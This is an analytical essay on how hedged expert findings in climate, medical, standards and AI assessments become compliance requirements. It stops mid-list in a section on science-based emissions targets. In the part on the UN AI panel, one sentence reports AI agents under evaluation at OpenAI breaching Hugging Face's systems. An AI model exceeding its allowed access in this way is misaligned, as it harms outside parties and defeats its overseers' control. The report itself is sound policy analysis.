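# How scientific consensus reports become compliance checklists: climate, medicine, technical standards and frontier AI

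## Consensus reports, standards and audits: what they are and how they connect

In a consensus report, an appointed panel of experts summarises what the evidence on a question shows and how sure the panel is. Governments and international bodies commission such reports on climate change, medicine and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. The findings come with qualifiers, which are words that limit a finding by stating a range, a probability, a level of confidence, a condition or an exception.

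Some of those findings later become requirements, which state what someone must do and are backed by law, contract, payment or certification. For instance, a company may have to report its emissions by a set method, or a hospital may lose money if its records do not show that patients received a certain drug. Hardening is the process by which a qualified finding becomes a requirement that an inspector, insurer, court or auditor can check. Several types of document come between the finding and the requirement, and they differ a good deal in who writes them and who must agree before publication.

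### Climate assessments

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It had 195 member countries in 2013 (Hicks and Ward, 2013). The IPCC appoints scientists to assess published research on how the climate is changing, what the effects are and what people could do about them, but it runs no experiments. Its principles commit it to neutrality on policy, although its reports may deal objectively with facts that bear on a particular policy (IPCC, 2013). The IPCC (2010) described the information it provides as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

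Governments agree the outline, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected leadership of each working group picks the authors. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the final draft of the summary. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, countries then sign off the text in one of three ways. They *accept* the full report without discussing it line by line, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced. They *adopt*, section by section, the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws the separate volumes together. They *approve* each Summary for Policymakers line by line.

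Once countries have accepted a full report, its authors may change it only to make small corrections or to keep it consistent with the summary. The summary must in turn agree with the facts in the full report, and the authors are present during approval to ensure that it does.

*Governmental Approval* describes IPCC approval sessions, drawing on Kari De Pryck's observation of the panel's plenary meetings from 2014 to 2022. A session usually lasts a week. Delegates amend the draft in track-changes mode while the authors answer them from a podium, and silence counts as agreement. If a few countries object to a sentence, they settle it with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many object, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group led jointly by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. When no wording satisfies everyone, the countries can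 record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the sentence.

Governments gain a text that they cannot easily dispute later in climate negotiations, and they use the session to protect their positions. In 2014 they fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both were relevant to the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors concluded that they had helped to write a summary *by* policymakers. But De Pryck finds that most government comments make the text clearer, and that delegates can hardly change a statement against the authors' will without bringing severe criticism on the organisation. John Broome, a philosopher among the authors, recalled that a paragraph on climate justice was nearly deleted and survived after authors threatened to resign. These cases and recollections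 show that governments trim awkward material, but not how often.

Approving a text does not commit a government to act on it. After the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. It later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing language "welcoming" the report at a UN climate conference.

The governments that control the wording of IPCC reports also control the timetable, which has lately been harder to agree on. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa reported that countries had failed, for the sixth time running, to agree when to publish the next set of assessments. They disagree over whether all three main reports should appear in time for the second global stocktake, the review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in 2028. Carbon Brief's *IPCC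 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that on 4 December they settled the 2027 budget and postponed the timetable decision to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the IPCC's own announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work is continuing under very difficult conditions.

### Clinical guidelines and technical standards

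Medical societies and public bodies, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, write clinical practice guidelines. They convene panels of clinicians and specialists in research methods, who review the trials and advise doctors how to treat a given kind of patient. The panel usually grades the quality of the evidence and the strength of its advice. A doctor may depart from a guideline when a patient does not fit it.

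A technical standard specifies how to make, measure or manage something so that different people get the same result. Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), made up of experts sent by national standards bodies, write many of them. Government agencies write others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, publishes measurement methods and guidance on subjects from cryptography to AI risk. The directives that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) require consensus for any international standard, meaning that the committee has resolved substantial objections. ISO committees use the verb "shall" for anything a user must do to conform. Nobody has to conform, however, until a law, a customer or an insurer requires it, which may happen years after the standard is written.

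### Two reports on AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed in all. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to an advisory panel. The printed list of nominators includes China, India and the European Union but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the text. Companies that build these systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also reviewed it. The report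 makes no specific policy recommendations.

The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created by the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked them for one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" summary report a year, wording close to the IPCC's, and excluded military uses from the panel's scope. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General chose the nominees from over 2,600 applicants, according to the UN, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

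The UN panel's members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, so one person now leads both AI assessments. At least two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also served as senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore not fully independent evidence.

The panel released a Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, covering seven domains from the economy to human rights, and the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. An advance unedited version of a thematic brief followed on 21 September. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

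No government approves either AI report line by line. In the Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims a "broad consensus among its members" but does not expect any of them to endorse every point. Without government approval, the scientists avoid the bargaining that IPCC authors face, but no government would have to explain why it rejected a sentence it had approved. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, treats this trade-off as the central problem. Oweke argues that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and an institution that fails to balance the two loses its authority.

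### Assessing, recommending, requiring, checking

All these documents involve four acts that people often confuse. Assessing means stating what the evidence shows and how sure the assessors are. Recommending means advising someone to do something. Requiring means obliging someone to do it, with a consequence if they do not. Checking means comparing what someone did, or more often the record of it, with the requirement. The specific item an auditor compares with the record is called the audit criterion.

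Each act can go wrong even when the one before it went right. Suppose a panel correctly finds that a drug prevents one stroke for every 200 people who take it. Advice to take the drug may still be poor, because it also depends on side effects, cost and what patients want. Even sound advice can make a bad obligation if many patients are reasonable exceptions, and an auditor can accurately check compliance with a bad obligation.

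The IPCC's assessment reports evaluate the evidence but do not recommend what to do. The IPCC goes further only in its Methodology Reports, which give countries practical guidelines for compiling greenhouse gas inventories. Guideline panels in medicine both evaluate evidence and make recommendations. The United Nations says its AI panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

These acts are easiest to confuse when a report comes out. At the launch of the Preliminary Report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait," as UN News (2026) reported. That recommendation came from Guterres, whose office allows him to make it, and not from the panel's mandate. The International AI Safety Report opens with forewords by ministers. In one of them, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw singles out capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, which are promises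 to take a set precaution if a model reaches a set ability. A hurried reader could think the scientists had recommended them.

### From a finding to an item on a checklist

Hardening usually takes six steps. The example in the table is invented, including the panel, the ministry and every figure.

| Step | The invented example | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts summarise the evidence with qualifiers | A panel finds that more fresh air in classrooms probably cuts sickness absence by 5 to 20 per cent (medium confidence). Most studies come from large schools in cold winters. | Detail of single studies |
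| Someone selects one finding | An official's briefing reads: "Fresh air cuts sickness absence." | The range, the confidence level, the cold winters |
| Someone turns it into a number or an action | A committee of engineers sets a limit on carbon dioxide of 900 parts per million. Pupils breathe the gas out, so a low reading suggests fresh air. | Absence itself |
| The number gains force | The ministry pays building grants only to schools that meet the limit. | Room for a school to do something else |
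| Someone checks it through records | An inspector looks for a log with one reading per classroom per month. | The air between readings |
| Someone revises it, or it stays | Eight years on, the panel credits most of the benefit to air filters. The ministry leaves the limit as it was. | The tie to current evidence |

Nobody in this chain behaves foolishly, given that the official had only two pages and the inspector has forty schools. Most of the judgement enters at the third step, where the committee chose a figure that no study had tested. It could equally have chosen 800, or an action such as opening the windows at every break. Carbon dioxide has become a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what people care about. At the fifth step, the audit criterion is that the log contains readings. A caretaker who takes them at half past seven, before any pupils arrive, will satisfy it with truthful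 entries. This is box-ticking, which means producing the record that a check requires without doing or achieving what the record is meant to show.

Real cases do not always follow this order. Engineers may specify a number long before any law refers to it. De Pryck notes that civil society groups have taken approved IPCC summaries straight to court as evidence, which leaves a judge to decide what the finding obliges anyone to do. Dropping a qualifier does not always remove scientific content. De Pryck reports a suggestion that governments insert caveats and vague terms to weaken a summary, so some of the words lost at the second step may be ones the authors never wanted.

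### Why anyone wants hardening

One reason to use a number is equal treatment. If the ministry in the example asked only for "adequate" ventilation, every inspector would judge by personal taste, and a persuasive head teacher would do better than a shy one. With a number, both must meet the same standard. But so must the large school in a cold city and the small one that keeps its windows open all year, which is unfair to the small school unless the rule has an exception.

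Another reason to set a limit is accountability. Nobody can breach an estimate such as "probably cuts absence by 5 to 20 per cent". If a ministry publishes a limit, a parent can check a log against it and complain, and the ministry cannot easily pretend that it meant something else.

The most practical reason for turning reports into checklists is that most people who must act on the evidence, such as caretakers, nurses, small manufacturers and judges, have neither the time nor the training to read it and need an instruction. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, so they may only be able to use the science in the form of a rule that an official can check.

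Policymakers who act early, however, may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Some governments have already acted. Since 2025, the EU has had a voluntary Code of Practice that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with its AI Act. The UN panel counts dozens of instruments in use around the world that aim to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, but finds that they rarely include measures of whether they work in practice.

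## How reports state uncertainty and how readers lose it

In the invented classroom example, the official's briefing dropped the range and the confidence level before anyone had written a rule. Real climate scientists, guideline panels and standards committees all follow written rules on how to word their conclusions. An IPCC author has to show how sure the scientists are. A guideline panel must also show how firmly it advises, while a standards committee only has to make clear what a user must do to conform.

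### Confidence and likelihood in climate assessments

The IPCC has stated uncertainty in much the same way since its fifth assessment of 2013–14. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to express their certainty about a key finding as either a level of confidence or a likelihood.

Confidence is a judgement about whether the finding is valid. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for combining them, so two teams could start from the same ratings and choose different levels. The level is not a probability, although "high confidence" meant about eight chances in ten in the 2007 assessment. Its meaning changed in the next report.

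Authors use likelihood terms when they can quantify the uncertainty with statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. Each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

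The bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". If the authors write that warming will "likely" fall within some range, they allow up to a one-in-three chance that it will not. "About as likely as not" means the odds are roughly even, and authors may not use it to say that they do not know. When they give a likelihood, they can leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high, so "very likely" with no stated confidence level implies at least high confidence.

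Expert groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also want authors to describe the extremes of a range as well as the middle, because an improbable outcome may do the most damage. Most rules need a single number, which leaves out the extremes.

### Certainty and strength in medical guidelines

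Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for getting from evidence to advice that keeps the two separate. More than 110 organisations endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*.

Panels that use GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low for each outcome that matters to patients. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) lists five reasons to lower a rating, including conflicting results and imprecise estimates, and three to raise it, including a very large effect. The overall rating is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision.

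The panel grades the strength of its recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, or the reverse, for nearly everyone concerned. A weak recommendation, which many panels call conditional, means that the balance probably favours the treatment but many well-informed patients would choose otherwise. In grading strength, the panel considers the certainty of the evidence, the size of the net benefit, how much patients' wishes vary and what the treatment costs.

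A panel can therefore make a weak recommendation even when the evidence is strong. Good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months for people with a certain advanced lung cancer, but the chemotherapy is hard on them, so the panel may reasonably leave the choice open. Conversely, only low-quality evidence supports giving vitamin K or plasma to limit bleeding into the brain in a patient on the blood thinner warfarin, yet a panel may strongly recommend it because the patient could die.

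Schünemann and colleagues generally discourage strong recommendations from low-certainty evidence, but they describe five situations that can justify one. The warfarin case is an example of the first. Another is when a treatment has modest proven benefits and weak evidence suggests it could do catastrophic harm, as with testosterone for men with prostate cancer. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong.

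The grades affect hardening because the handbook ties them to how administrators may use a recommendation. A strong recommendation can become policy in most situations and can serve as a performance measure, a score of how often a provider did a specified thing for eligible patients. For a weak recommendation, the measure should cover only whether doctor and patient discussed the options properly. The handbook warns that courts, insurers and others should never treat even strong recommendations "as dictates", since following them will be a mistake for some patients. Some hospital measures ignored such exceptions and harmed people.

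This arrangement works only if panels reserve strong recommendations for cases that deserve them. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (Alexander et al., 2014) examined 43 World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE and rated both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendations. Of their 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55 per cent) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

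Some of those 160 could have been legitimate exceptions, so Alexander, Brito and colleagues re-examined them in a follow-up, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016). They judged that only 25 fitted one of the five situations. In 33 cases the panel had rated the evidence too harshly. Another 29 were statements of good practice, which do not need a grade. The remaining 73 should have been conditional. So about a quarter of all the strong recommendations were stronger than GRADE's own guidance allows, which is well below 55 per cent but still a lot.

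Newer counts vary with the field and with what the researchers include. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations, or 64 per cent, rested on evidence of low or very low certainty or on no studies. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where trials are scarce and the life-threatening exception often applies. The researchers matched more than two thirds of the recommendations with low or very low certainty to one of the five situations. They also cite earlier studies that put the share at 12 per cent in UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook, and 47 per cent in guidelines on infectious diseases.

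*Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73 per cent of 2,303 strong recommendations from 23 American medical societies between 2019 and 2023 had evidence rated below "strong". This figure can't be compared with the WHO one because it includes moderate evidence, which GRADE accepts as a basis for strong advice. About 20 per cent of the recommendations rested on weak or very weak evidence, and another 20 per cent had no evidence or unrated evidence.

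Chong and colleagues point to research suggesting that panels do this partly because some members fear that doctors will ignore conditional advice, and some want to satisfy health ministries. The fear has some basis, since countries adopt the WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. A panel that wants its advice followed has a reason to call it strong whatever the evidence, and an official who bases a performance measure on that label cannot tell why the panel chose it.

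### "Shall", "should" and "may" in technical standards

Technical standards do not grade certainty. The ISO/IEC (2021) drafting rules instead sort provisions by verb. Committees use "shall" for a requirement, which permits no deviation; "should" for a recommendation, which they think particularly suitable without ruling out other options; and "may" for permission. The rules keep "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law of nature.

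A requirement also has to be objectively verifiable. Committees cannot write "sufficiently strong", because that is a matter of opinion, and they cannot specify how long a product will last unless a test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. The requirements may therefore omit a property that matters a great deal to buyers because nobody has a quick test for it. Where possible, committees are to specify performance and leave the design open. The drafters give the example of a table, which should be required to withstand certain loads rather than to have four wooden legs. They concede, though, that performance tests can be long and expensive, while the number of legs is easy to check.

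Certification bodies, the companies that audit organisations against a standard and issue certificates, look only for breaches of "shall". Their rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, defines a nonconformity as "non-fulfilment of a requirement". In *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020), a questioner asked European Accreditation, the association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, whether a certification body could define a major nonconformity by its effect on the objectives of the client's management system. The association objected that an auditor could then record a nonconformity against a client that had met every requirement. The auditor must first find a requirement that the client has not met, and only then judge how serious the failure is. Auditors may also note "opportunities for improvement", but these are not failures.

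The limit means companies are treated the same whichever auditor they get. Inderjit Arora, who belongs to a group that monitors the quality management standard ISO 9001, wants lead auditor training to make clear that notes and guidelines are never requirements. But Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warn that a judge might still expect a company to have known and followed content that was not formally binding.

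A committee that is unsure of a finding can write "should", which auditors will skip, or "shall", which hides the doubt. Under "shall", a company that departs from the clause for sensible reasons still fails the audit. GRADE at least labels weak recommendations as weak.

### How the International AI Safety Report words its doubts

The 2026 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues expresses uncertainty mostly in ordinary English. Its list of recent developments states that AI adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America will "likely remain below 10%". In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, but here the word has no defined probability range.

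The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. "Plausible" doesn't indicate which outcome is most likely, so readers can pick whichever one suits their argument. The chair's foreword describes one remedy, which was to draw on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

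The phrase most easily misread is "could not rule out". In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tests can fail to rule this out because a model is dangerous or because the tests are weak. A hurried reader could shorten the finding to "AI helps novices make weapons" or, with as little justification, to "there is no proof that AI helps". The companies' decision was still defensible. It resembles GRADE's exception for catastrophic harm, in which weak evidence justifies firm action.

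Likelihood bands would be hard to assign for much of frontier AI, because the systems change within months and there are no long series of measurements. A confidence level requires only a judgement of how much evidence there is and how far the experts agree, so an AI report could give one for each main finding.

### How qualifiers disappear

Scientists themselves routinely drop qualifiers. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described the process in *Laboratory Life* (1979), after Latour had spent nearly two years in a Salk Institute laboratory that studied brain hormones. They arranged scientists' statements on a scale. Speculations, which scientists mostly voice in conversation or at the end of a paper, are at the bottom. Claims further up carry "modalities", words that indicate who reported the claim, by what method and how firmly. Higher still, the same claims appear in textbooks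 without modalities, and those at the top are so familiar that nobody bothers to state them. On this account, scientists in a laboratory spend much of their effort persuading colleagues to repeat their claims without the modalities, while their rivals try to put them back.

The scale describes how a fact becomes established, and it applies equally to a mistake. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one belief through the medical literature. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscles of people with the wasting disease inclusion body myositis, and damages those muscles. He collected every English-language paper on the belief that he could find in the PubMed database and mapped the citations between them. The network had 242 papers and 675 citations,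 which formed 220,553 separate chains of support.

The belief rested on very little data. Four papers whose original results supported it received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to original results, and six papers whose results weakened or contradicted it received the rest. Reviews and other papers without their own data then spread the claim. Some hypotheses came to be treated as fact only because later authors cited them as fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The study covers one belief in one small field, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But it does show that a panel that counted papers, or a reader who followed a few references back, would have concluded that the belief was well supported.

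Qualifiers can also be lost within a single page. A 2022 IPCC report found, with medium confidence, that the global economic benefit of limiting warming to 2°C exceeded the cost of cutting emissions in most of the studies it assessed. Chandrasekhar, Dunne and colleagues (2022) quote that finding in full in *In-depth Q&A*, a careful guide for the website Carbon Brief. A few paragraphs earlier, in the introduction, they write "Overall, the economy would benefit from limiting global warming". A reader who stopped there would miss the temperature limit, the confidence level and the fact that the finding applied to most of the studies.

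Even when the uncertainty terms are kept, readers may not take them as the authors meant. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the 2007 assessment and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Some could consult the IPCC's table of terms, while others saw a numerical range beside the word. Their answers leaned towards the middle, with "very likely" taken to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" something more probable. Answers also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change. They were closer to the official meaning when the range appeared in the sentence.

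Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages, with more than 10,000 participants and eight sentences, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). In every sample, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and they did better when the numerical range was printed next to the word. The volunteers were members of the public reading isolated sentences, and officials who have the whole report and can telephone a scientist might do better. Mastrandrea and colleagues mention that readers may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the outcome seems.

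These experiments complicate the usual complaint that readers make science sound too certain. In Greenberg's network, repetition made a weak claim seem more certain, whereas Budescu's readers understood strong findings as weaker than they were. The two problems also need different remedies, because putting a number in the sentence helps readers who misjudge "very likely" but not readers who only see a version without the number.

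People's tendency to be too certain of a result may depend on how far they are from the work that produced it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had seen the tests and knew what could be wrong with them. People who were committed to the missile programmes but did not produce the figures trusted them most. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons, such as crewed bombers, were more doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

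The officials, managers and auditors who turn findings into requirements are users of this kind, so by this pattern they should be surer than the scientists. But MacKenzie sketched the curve to summarise historical research, not from a survey, and it does not fit every case. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who spent years among climate modellers in the United States, argued in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that some of them were less alert to the flaws in their models than certain scientists who used the results. These modellers may have become attached to what they had built.

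### When dropping a qualifier is right

A report that never dropped a doubt would also mislead. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. The IPCC's statements on human influence became more certain over time. The 2001 assessment judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The judgement on humanity's part in the warming rose to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. The 2021 assessment called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. That statement is broader than the earlier ones, as it does not say how much of the warming people caused. The assessment still gave that amount as a best estimate, 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C.

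Decision makers also need plain statements. A doctor has to prescribe the drug or not, and an inspector has to pass the building or fail it. As the US Preventive Services Task Force wrote, in a passage that Schünemann and colleagues quote, "Decision makers do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence." GRADE therefore encourages panels to make recommendations, though weak ones, even when their confidence in the evidence is low. A company planning its emissions likewise needs a target rather than a range of model results, which is partly why so many settled on a cut of 45 per cent by 2030.

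A cut-off of this kind is a decision about where to act, but readers can easily mistake it for a discovery about where the danger starts. The mistake matters most when someone has to revise the number or judge an exception. The IPCC guards against it with the "traceable account", a passage in the full chapter that sets out the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding, so that readers of the short version can look up what it omits and why. Medical panels that give strong advice on weak evidence could do the same by naming the exception they rely on. None of the eight Irish guidelines did so, even where Chong and colleagues could work out afterwards which exception applied.

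## How climate findings became accounting rules and company targets

IPCC reports can give a range and a confidence level for every finding, but a company's accountant has to enter a single figure. Accountants now rely on two figures based on IPCC reports. One converts methane and other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and the other is the percentage by which a company should cut its emissions each year. In both cases, scientists published several numbers or a range, and people outside the IPCC chose one figure.

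### Putting different gases on one scale

Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they trap heat and how long they last. Methane traps far more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide, but it lasts only about 12 years in the air on average. Roughly two fifths of the carbon dioxide released is still there after a century.

The global warming potential (GWP) puts such gases on one scale. It adds up the warming effect of one kilogram of a gas, year by year, over a chosen period of H years, and divides the total by the same sum for one kilogram of carbon dioxide:

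GWP(H) = total warming effect of the gas over H years ÷ total warming effect of carbon dioxide over H years

"Warming effect" here means radiative forcing, the extra energy the gas keeps in the climate system, not the resulting rise in temperature. Multiplying the tonnes of a gas by its GWP gives tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent", the unit in which countries and companies report emissions.

The IPCC's 2013 assessment put methane's global warming potential (GWP) at 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years. A company that leaks one tonne of methane would therefore record 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent using the 20-year value and 28 using the 100-year value. The values differ because methane leaves the atmosphere much faster than carbon dioxide. Methane has about four fifths of its total warming effect in the first 20 years, so extending the period to 100 years adds only a quarter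 to its 20-year figure, while carbon dioxide's figure grows about 3.7 times. Multiplying 84 by 1.25 and dividing by 3.7 gives roughly 28.

Now suppose the company can afford either to stop that leak or to replace a boiler, which would cut 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Replacing the boiler is better over 100 years, when the leak counts as 28 tonnes, but stopping the leak is better over 20 years, when it counts as 84. Physics doesn't determine which period to use. Someone worried about how heat will damage coral reefs in the next two decades has reason to prefer 20 years, while someone who cares most about the 22nd century has reason to prefer 100. Any fixed period also has an odd cutoff, since a 100-year period counts warming in year 99 in full but excludes warming in year 101.

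The 2013 assessment said, "There is no scientific argument for selecting 100 years compared with other choices." It called the choice a value judgement because the answer depends on how much weight people give to effects at different times. It also reported another measure, which compares the temperature rise at the end of the period instead of adding up the warming effect along the way. On that measure, a tonne of methane counts as only 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide after 100 years.

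### How 100 years became the rule

The IPCC introduced the global warming potential (GWP) in its first report, in 1990, with little confidence that it was the right tool. The report said that no universally accepted method existed for combining all the relevant factors, and that it used a simple approach partly to illustrate the difficulties. It gave values for 20, 100 and 500 years and described the three periods as "candidates for discussion" with no special significance.

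In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions of six gases or groups of gases, counted together, so they needed a way to convert the gases to a common unit. Governments chose the 100-year global warming potentials from the IPCC's second report, of 1995. Their decision mentioned the "inherent and complicated uncertainties" in these estimates, but this caveat had no effect on any country's total. Countries could also report figures based on other periods, for information only.

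In *The global warming potential: the need for an interdisciplinary retrial* (2009), Keith Shine, a University of Reading meteorologist who had helped write the 1990 chapter, pointed out how tentatively the chapter had offered the idea and how firmly the treaty had then fixed it. As his title suggests, he wanted specialists from other fields to join physical scientists in re-examining the choice. By then, countries had built their emissions inventories and carbon trading on the 100-year figure, and changing it would have changed each country's obligations.

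Company accounting followed the treaty. The World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most companies use. It sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, scope 2 covers those from the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers those from the rest of its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. A 2013 amendment requires companies to use the IPCC's 100-year values and recommends, but does not require, the latest ones. IFRS S2, the climate disclosure standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in 2023, requires the latest 100-year values unless a regulator demands others.

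The latest values matter because scientists have kept revising them. The table gives the IPCC's figures for methane and some of the rules that have used them.

| IPCC report | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Rules that used the 100-year value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63 | 21 | |
| 1995 | 56 | 21 | Kyoto Protocol, 2008–2012 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 | Kyoto Protocol, 2013–2020 |
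| 2013 | 84 | 28 | Reporting under the Paris Agreement |
| 2021 (methane from fossil fuels) | 82.5 | 29.8 | IFRS S2 |

A country that leaked a tonne of methane in 2010 reported it as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, although the IPCC had raised the figure to 25 three years earlier. The old value understated the leak by 16 per cent. Governments had a legitimate reason to keep it, since they had used it to calculate their 1990 baselines and switching partway through would have changed their targets.

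The single values also omit a wide margin of error. The 2021 report gives the 100-year figure for fossil methane as 29.8 plus or minus 11. Choosing 20 years instead of 100 has a larger effect, nearly tripling the number. Using an outdated value causes a modest error, but the choice of period determines whether methane looks minor or urgent.

The rule is still useful because it puts all greenhouse gases in one unit. A government can set a single limit for all of them and let companies find the cheapest cuts, and an auditor can check the arithmetic. If each company could pick its own period, a natural gas producer would choose 100 years, while a competing coal producer would publicize the gas producer's emissions measured over 20 years.

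### What the IPCC found in 2018

The second figure, the yearly cut, comes from the IPCC's 2018 special report on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Its summary for policymakers described scenarios with "no or limited overshoot", in which warming never passes 1.5°C or passes it only slightly before falling back. In those scenarios, the world's net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 to 2030 (interquartile range 40 to 60 per cent) and reach net zero around 2050 (interquartile range 2045 to 2055). Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they put in.

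The interquartile range covers the middle half of the scenarios, so a quarter of them cut emissions faster and a quarter more slowly. It is not a margin of error, because each scenario is the output of a computer model given assumptions about population, technology and policy, and research teams choose which scenarios to run. The finding describes what happens in scenarios that meet the goal. It does not recommend a cut for the world, let alone for one company.

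### How the finding became 4.2 per cent a year

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) turned climate findings into company targets. Four organisations set it up in 2015: the World Resources Institute, the conservation charity WWF, the United Nations Global Compact and CDP, which collects companies' environmental data. SBTi publishes methods for setting emissions targets and approves, or "validates", the targets companies submit. *Pathways to Net-Zero* (Chang, Anderson and Aden, 2021) sets out how SBTi arrived at its percentage, in steps where the judgements are easy to identify, and describes the result as "a combination of science and principled judgements".

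1. The team started from the IPCC's estimate that the world could emit about 500 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a 50 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C.
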